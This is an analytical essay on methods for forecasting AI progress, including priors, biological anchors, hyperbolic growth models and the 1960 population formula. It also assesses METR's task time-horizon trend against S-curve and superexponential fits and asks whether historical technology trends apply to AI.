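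A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, objects that the setup is artificial because it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson replies that the trials are a convenient way to describe a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that $p = 1/300$ means a century of work has a 25% chance of succeeding. The objection affects the model's wording more than its numbers. Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires many separate achievements. If the chance over the first century stays the same, a version with a hundred achievements gives a 6.9% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

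A more damaging weakness, which Davidson lists himself, is that the framework excludes all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low.

The method is more useful for testing the common argument that decades of failure show AGI to be remote. In Davidson's model, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% would have needed to believe, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

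### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about intelligence with one about a measurable quantity.

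The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Forecast how far better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Forecast how much computation the largest project will be able to buy, from trends in prices and spending.
4. Find the year in which the amount available reaches the amount needed.

The first step uses estimates from biology. Davidson, who borrowed some of the anchors for his own report, gives figures for the lowest and highest. By one estimate, the brain performs about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years contain about $10^9$ seconds, so a person who learns until the age of thirty uses about $10^{24}$ operations. For the highest anchor, Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about $10^{41}$ operations. Estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network that does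 about as much computation as a brain fall between these two. Cotra assigns 90% of the probability to the anchors together and leaves 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low.

The extremes differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, which seems to make the method useless. Exponential growth makes it less so. If the largest training run uses $C$ operations in 2020 and grows by a factor $g$ each year, it reaches a requirement $R$ in the year

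$$T = 2020 + \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

The table starts from the $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and gives the year in which training runs would reach each requirement. The requirements in the middle rows are round numbers between the two extremes.

| Operations needed | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 4 times a year | 6.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
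| $10^{24}$ (one human lifetime) | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 |
| $10^{30}$ | 2036 | 2031 | 2028 |
| $10^{36}$ | 2051 | 2041 | 2035 |
| $10^{41}$ (evolution) | 2064 | 2049 | 2041 |

If computation grows fourfold a year, a millionfold error in the biological estimate moves the date by only ten years. An error in the growth rate can matter just as much. Davidson's faster scenario, based on the high end of Cotra's draft, has computation becoming a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on one training run reaching $100 billion. Together, these imply that the computation used in a training run grows about 2.5-fold a year. The middle growth rate comes from DeepMind's plan. The last column adds the effect of better algorithms, about 1.7-fold a year. This rate comes from an OpenAI analysis, which found that the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test fell 44-fold in seven years.

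The table simplifies Cotra's method, which used probability distributions instead of single values. The later dates in the two faster columns are also too early, because nobody could sustain fourfold growth until 2049. But the table shows how a forecaster could be right that computation drives progress and still predict a date more than a decade too late.

### The dispute over the anchors

Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*. The estimates mattered because Open Philanthropy was deciding how to spend a large part of the money in its field.

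Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written largely as an imaginary dialogue. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky grants that people can foresee that a technology will eventually exist, as they did with nuclear weapons, though they did not foresee that those would arrive in 1945. In his view, almost nobody gets the date right until the event is about two years away, and often not even then. He also objects that researchers will find more efficient routes to intelligence than the ones biology took, so the amount of computation that brains or evolution used is a poor guide to how much an AI will need.

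Yudkowsky claimed that the method is uninformative and that its dates were too late. He had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, although not entirely seriously. Events since then support the second claim much better than the first. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But it also credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and the success of scaling, which means improving AI by using more computation. Alexander thinks she was right about most of the assumptions that her contemporaries challenged.

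Nobody can score the forecast properly yet, because 2052 is far off and even 2031, the year by which it gave a 10% chance, has not arrived. People who judge the forecast too late are comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. Cotra herself later published an update with earlier dates.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more modest use of the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but argues that the method can still limit the range of reasonable dates. This defense has held up fairly well against the view that advanced AI was centuries away. It is less helpful for choosing between 2030 and 2050, because the bound is only a date by which AI should probably arrive, and a better algorithm could bring it much sooner.

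The weights given to the anchors are another weak point. David Roodman, an Open Philanthropy colleague who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. In this approach, Cotra gives each rival anchor a probability weight and adds up the results. Past data cannot determine these weights, because no one has yet built the kind of AI whose training computation the anchors estimate. Cotra's data on prices and spending are good, but her central date also depends on how plausible she finds each comparison with biology.

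### Faster and faster economic growth

The remaining method uses past accelerations in the world economy to judge whether to expect another, and needs no estimate of what AI requires. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years, largely from a series compiled by the economist Brad De Long. He found three periods of roughly exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth was about a hundred times faster in each new period than in the one before.

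If this pattern continues, the next period should begin once the economy has grown by a factor of a few hundred in the current one, which takes about eight doublings. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced an early version of the work, put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years, so eight doublings take about 120 years. Hanson thought the industrial period had already lasted about a century. A hundredfold speedup would then cut the doubling time to about 55 days.

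In 1998 Hanson wrote that the next growth mode might begin within about 50 years and have a doubling time between one month and four years. In 2000 he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. The pattern of past modes does not identify what would cause the next one. AI is one candidate. In a separate economic model of his, growth rises from 4.3% a year without machine intelligence to 45% with it.

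Three modes provide only two transitions, which is very little evidence for a rule about the third. The boundaries between modes are also disputable. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the fast growth of the past two centuries could come from a new mode or from one continuous acceleration. If the acceleration is continuous, growth should keep speeding up without a transition to a new mode.

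Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the human trajectory*, worked out the second view. He built on work by the economist Michael Kremer, in which people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. If $Y$ is world output, the core of such a model is

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{b}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Growth is exponential when $b$ is zero and hyperbolic when $b$ is positive.

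Roodman made the model stochastic by adding random shocks, so it produces a range of dates instead of one. As in Farmer and Lafond's model of costs, the shocks have lasting effects, because each one changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives its main result as a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043. A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* puts the median date for infinite output at 2047.

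Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the human system is unstable, not as something he expects to happen. He thinks the instability could lead to a collapse as well as a boom, which makes the model much more a warning about the range of possible futures than a forecast for the 2040s.

Roodman's model fits recent data badly. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), also by Davidson, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The model predicts growth of about 7% for 2020. On a logarithmic scale, 7% is about halfway from 2% to 24%, so the model places the economy about halfway to explosive growth when it may hardly have started. Davidson calculates that correcting this would more than double the wait for explosive growth, because the early doublings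 take the longest in a hyperbolic model.

Roodman replies that growth has slowed before, and each earlier slowdown ended with a burst of innovation such as the Enlightenment. He acknowledges that this time may be different. A long pause is compatible with his view, but it removes much of the reason to trust a date from the fitted curve.

Economists have objected to the mathematics too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* considers models in which AI replaces all human labor, so that output depends only on capital, including the AI systems themselves. If capital $K$ grows at a rate proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, output becomes infinite in finite time when $\alpha$ is above 1, but diminishing returns eventually slow growth when $\alpha$ is even slightly below 1. The article concludes that forecasts of explosive growth rest on a "knife-edge" assumption.

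This is a strong objection to infinite growth but a weaker one to a long boom. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the growth rate halves only after capital has grown about a millionfold. So whether growth could start at 30% a year and stay near that rate for decades depends less on the exact threshold than on whether AI can replace human labor, which data from before AI cannot show.

### The population forecast of 1960

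A hyperbolic forecast of world population has reached its predicted date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for population growth in *Science*. They used 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). They argued that, unlike other animals, people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can overcome more of the obstacles to its growth.

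They assumed that the growth rate rises with the population $N$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1/k}$$

Solving this equation and fitting it to the data gave

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. The typical error of the fit was about 7%. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was partly a joke. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster supposedly chose his birthday.

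The date also seemed stable. The three researchers calculated that, from the population figures of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when extended backward, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so its close fit over two thousand years did not guarantee that it held outside that period.

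The forecast did well for three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK reports that it started to fall behind around 1993. Uncertainty in the population figures could explain the difference. After that, the gap between the formula and the actual population widened quickly. The formula gives 5.5 billion people for 1993, 11 billion for 2010, 27 billion for 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, which is the number the formula gives for 2004.

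The trend ended because prosperity stopped leading to larger families. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven population growth by keeping more children alive, not by leading people to have more children. Once fewer children died, parents chose smaller families, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) also cites wider access to education. The United Nations now projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

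When the paper came out, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He and his colleagues wanted societies to control their growth, and wrote that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, though largely through the private decisions of families, and this fall made the forecast wrong.

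### What a missed singularity date refutes

The 1960 formula fails as a forecast of population in 2026, and its assumption that more people always means faster population growth fails too. But the earlier acceleration still appears in the historical data. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth, although only from about 1700. Before that, growth was exponential at first and then gradually sped up. The paper's curve for the hyperbolic period reaches infinity in 2030, only a few years later than the original. Better historical data would therefore not have corrected the forecast, because the error was to assume that the causes of growth would stay the same.

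The missed date also leaves open whether AI could bring the acceleration back. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that economic growth stopped accelerating because population stopped responding to it. Richer societies no longer had more children, so the number of people who might have new ideas no longer grew in proportion to wealth. If money could buy AI researchers, higher output would again lead to more research, restoring the feedback loop. Open Philanthropy uses the same reasoning to explain how growth could accelerate for thousands of years, stay steady for more than a century, and then accelerate again with advanced AI.

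This argument does not depend on any curve reaching infinity in a particular year, so the failure of 1960 cannot refute it. But the historical curve cannot be used to date an AI-driven takeoff, because the timing depends on when AI can do research well enough to replace people, and the growth data contain no information about that. The ship-size hyperbola and the population formula both described an acceleration but contained no information about what would end it. Roodman's date of 2047 has the same limitation, and the economy had already fallen behind his curve when he published it.

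Growth rates are a better guide to such a takeoff than levels. Under von Foerster's formula, population growth had to rise from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1993. Origo dates the peak of the population explosion to the early 1960s, so the acceleration was already ending when the formula appeared. Yet the population stayed close to the predicted curve for another thirty years.

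## Have AI's own trends held?

Most of AI's own trends have continued or sped up. AI Impacts found no jump in image recognition or computer chess equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. This is only limited evidence of smooth progress, because AI improves so fast that almost no jump could be that large. The best-known recent measure, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. It has passed the ceiling of an S-curve that researchers fitted to it, but testers have measured less growth than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted.

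### Image recognition and chess

The ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, asked teams to write programs that label photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet labeled 16.4% of the images wrong. Every other entry that year, and every entry in the previous two years, got at least 25% wrong. Much of the field soon switched to neural networks. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three to six years ahead of the trend.

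The size of the jump depends on how one expresses the error rate. It is three years of progress for the raw percentage, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal. AI Impacts finds the last two more plausible, since going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error rate of 2%. But the two years of earlier results give only one yearly change, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

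Measured in raw percentage points, a ten-year discontinuity was barely possible. AlexNet's improvement of about nine points equaled four years of earlier progress, so the earlier rate was a little over two points a year. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead of the trend.

Computer chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has programs play each other on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) follows the top rating from 1984 to 2018 and assumes a linear trend. It finds regular progress except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, and no discontinuity as large as ten years.

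Part of that jump came from a change in the test. The association moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory, and at the same time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Other rating lists, which kept the same hardware, also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, but by less. AI Impacts notes that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at that time, roughly the difference between the Swedish list's jump and the jumps on the other lists.

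The Swedish list can't show whether Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was ahead of its time, because Deep Blue ran on special-purpose hardware.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Neither record covers language models, which most forecasts are now about. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure for them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR chose this ranking because it had noticed that AI systems often had the skills for each step of a job but failed to complete many steps in a row.

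To find a model's time horizon, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. METR then plots the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date, so a straight line means exponential growth.

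GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a person who already knew the code would need less time.

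| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

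Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others. The figures down to Opus 4.5 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks than the original study. METR's later figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

### Three growth rates from one table

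METR's original study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published a table with three doubling times that differ mainly in the release date of the earliest model they include. The projections below start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | After one year | By September 2026 |
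|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | 49 hours |

The forecasts for one year ahead differ by a factor of almost five. A longer record usually gives a better estimate of a rate, as Farmer and Lafond found for costs, but only if the rate has been steady. The 196.5-day figure also mixes two sets of measurements, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks.

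GPT-6 Astra is a test of the three rates. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's figure falls between the two faster projections for September 2026, closer to the fastest. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given about a third of Astra's figure. The comparison is rough because the Astra figure is secondhand and comes from a newer set of tasks.

Several forecasters underestimated the change. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours that February. Some expectations for 2025 had been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by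 August. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and he put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days.

Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on automatically scored attempts) very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. According to Faisal, METR's update of November 2026 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), which is longer than 88.6 days but much shorter than seven months. It is too early to tell whether the predicted slowdown has begun, especially since METR changed its tasks again.

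Changing the tasks can alter the measured trend even if the models stay the same. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and admits it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

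### When models outgrow the test

To measure a model's time horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded collection "nearly saturated". METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

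Near this ceiling, small technical choices matter more. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that keeps estimates from becoming too extreme. This lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to about 4.9. Later that month, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined other choices, including whether to count the roughly 15% of tasks that are public and that models might have seen in training. Leaving them out makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons but cuts that of Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR attributes this drop to the model's high scores, which seem legitimate, on one group of public research tasks.

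The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR suggests that correcting for this noise could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it considers any reduction from 0% to 60% possible.

These errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If METR overestimates every horizon by the same factor $c$, then

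$$\log(ch) = \log c + \log h$$

and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, confirmed this with METR's data. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also ignore people who tried a task and failed. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

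An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. One possible source, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make those tasks look too short, so the growth in horizons would look too slow.

In November 2026, METR addressed the ceiling with new, much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also used more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker where success requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.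 Forecasters can be more confident in extending the software trend than in applying it to work that requires this kind of judgment.

### An S-curve that later models exceeded

In its original study, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects the logistic curve because, with no sign yet of a slowdown, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

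In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. In their fit, growth stopped speeding up and began to slow on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized percentage errors. Minimizing errors in minutes gives almost no weight to a model with a horizon of a few seconds, so the latest models dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

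Later models provide a better test. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A curve that fits to within about 5 minutes must have passed close to 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. That estimate was very uncertain, but Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the newer tasks, so the ceiling was clearly too low.

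The same paper contains a more elaborate model with a later plateau. It treats a system's ability as the product of two factors, the basic language model and step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve. The basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

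That forecast was also too low. METR's curve doubles every seven months, so even starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, it would have reached less than 11 hours by July 2026, which Opus 4.6 had already exceeded in February.

Ge and colleagues did not claim to have made a rigorous forecast, but part of their argument still holds. They show mathematically that the product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. Growth looks steady only while new sources of improvement take over as old ones fade. An exponential forecast therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding new sources, and data on past horizons cannot establish that they will.

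### Growth faster than exponential

The opposite idea is that each doubling takes less time than the one before. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes such a curve. Suppose the first doubling takes time $D$ and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$D + 0.9D + 0.81D + \dots = \frac{D}{1 - 0.9} = 10D$$

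If the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after about five and a half years. With a 5% reduction this takes eleven years, and with 15% it takes less than four. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date, so a model that can do one-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that can do one-day tasks, provided the first doubling takes equally long.

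The recent data are too noisy to determine by what percentage each doubling is shorter than the last. Three doublings of 110 days each take 330 days. If the first takes 110 days and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, they take 298 days. That difference is about a month, but a 30% error in one horizon moves its place on the trend by almost two months. An overall speedup since 2019 fits a curve with steadily shorter doublings, but it also fits a single switch to a faster exponential rate around 2024.

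Within months, readers were judging the *AI 2027* curve. A commenter in the thread about GPT-5 read the faster-than-exponential line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and considered GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. The commenter was right about 2025, but the evidence soon looked less decisive. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026.

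The gap has since widened. Naam reports that the original curve predicted AI would complete tasks that take people months by November 2026. If that means at least two months, and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a horizon of one work week would need about eleven more months to reach it. The curve was therefore a few months early at the four-hour mark and about a year early by late 2026, as one would expect if the curve keeps getting steeper and real progress doesn't. The scenario's forecasts have since been updated.

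Other parts of the *AI 2027* scenario may have fared better. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks progress is several months ahead of the scenario, but he is comparing how much AI speeds up AI research, not the length of tasks it can complete.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

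The index has kept rising at roughly the faster pace. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with 16.4 points since August 2025 on a version that OpenAI tracks internally.

The index and METR's horizons agree well. Naam's rule of thumb is that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven or eight months, and 15 points one every four months, which is close to METR's rates before and after the speedup. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

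Both measures may also overstate how general the speedup was. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speedup on three metrics, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on these fields, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting one.

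One company's trend can also differ from the field's. Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. If so, the field as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did.

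### Tests and everyday research

A trend that holds on tests can still fail in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

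OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of tasks of about three hours, while METR's 50% horizon was about 40 hours, some 13 times as long. Naam quotes an estimate that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer, so much of the gap may come from how METR times people.

The pace is more similar. In March, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. If the same was true of shorter tasks, agents then completed about a third of one-to-two-hour tasks. By October they completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of tasks they completed at that rate had quadrupled in seven months, doubling every three and a half months. This rough calculation assumes that researchers gave the agents similar work throughout, but according to iXBT, OpenAI warns that they may not have.

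Naam reaches a much less favorable conclusion by requiring 80% success. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than the test trends would predict. Both results can be correct, because agents may be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Forecasts about work that someone checks can use the 50% trend, but forecasts about unsupervised work should use the slower trend at high reliability.

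### A ten-year jump on a fast trend

A British warship had to be only about 4% larger than expected to meet the ten-year threshold. METR's time horizon doubles every 196.5 days, which gives between 18 and 19 doublings in ten years, so a model would have to multiply the horizon by about 390,000 to meet the same threshold.

This would mean a jump from Opus 4.5 to tasks that take a person roughly a thousand years of full-time work. With a doubling time of 88.6 days, the jump would have to be a factor of about 2.5 trillion. No plausible new model could pass either threshold, so a finding that AI has had no ten-year discontinuities is almost no evidence about whether its progress is smooth.

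If the model after Opus 4.5 had been able to complete tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, the length of tasks that models can complete would have increased 375-fold, which few people would call gradual. AI Impacts would not have counted this as a discontinuity, because it would have been only two to five years ahead of trend, depending on which of METR's three doubling times one uses.

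Measuring jumps in years lets researchers compare ships with superconductors and gives planners an idea of how much preparation time they have lost. But it doesn't measure how much more the new system can do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that no test score can measure this either. A higher score probably means a better model, but it can't show how much better, since a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. The three answers for AlexNet are a mild example of this problem.

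Lowering the threshold would catch more of the jumps that matter for AI, but also more measurement errors. Opus 4.6 appeared about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 12 hours instead of 4.9. On the 196.5-day trend, that increase should have taken more than eight months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months early. If the public tasks are excluded, its horizon is 40% shorter and it was only about five weeks early.

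## Is AI similar enough to ships, aircraft and electricity for the comparison to hold?

Older technologies are a reasonable guide to how slowly AI may spread through the economy and how badly its first versions may work. But they did not do the research that improved them, so they are a poor guide to what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Researchers who treat smooth progress as normal want a specific reason to expect anything else from AI. Their critics think AI is obviously different and that a list of past technologies proves little about something so new. By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing amount of AI research, but public measurements did not show the whole field speeding up continuously.

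### Smooth progress as the default

*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced AI Impacts' collection of arguments for a jump in AI progress. In it, Grace was disappointed that the debate had changed so few minds. Her group puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump. It takes an outside view, starting from how rarely other technologies have made large jumps, and asks what would make AI an exception.

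A small technical gain can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat is the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with an example. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 meters a second, and today's bullets reach only 100. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on making the faster gun. When one succeeds, bullet speed jumps, but buyers also pay far more, so the value they get for their money hardly changes. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, because explosive power per unit of mass jumped in 1945 but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so.

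This argument works only if people can predict the threshold, because nobody will spend a hundred times as much to reach a speed they don't know is special.

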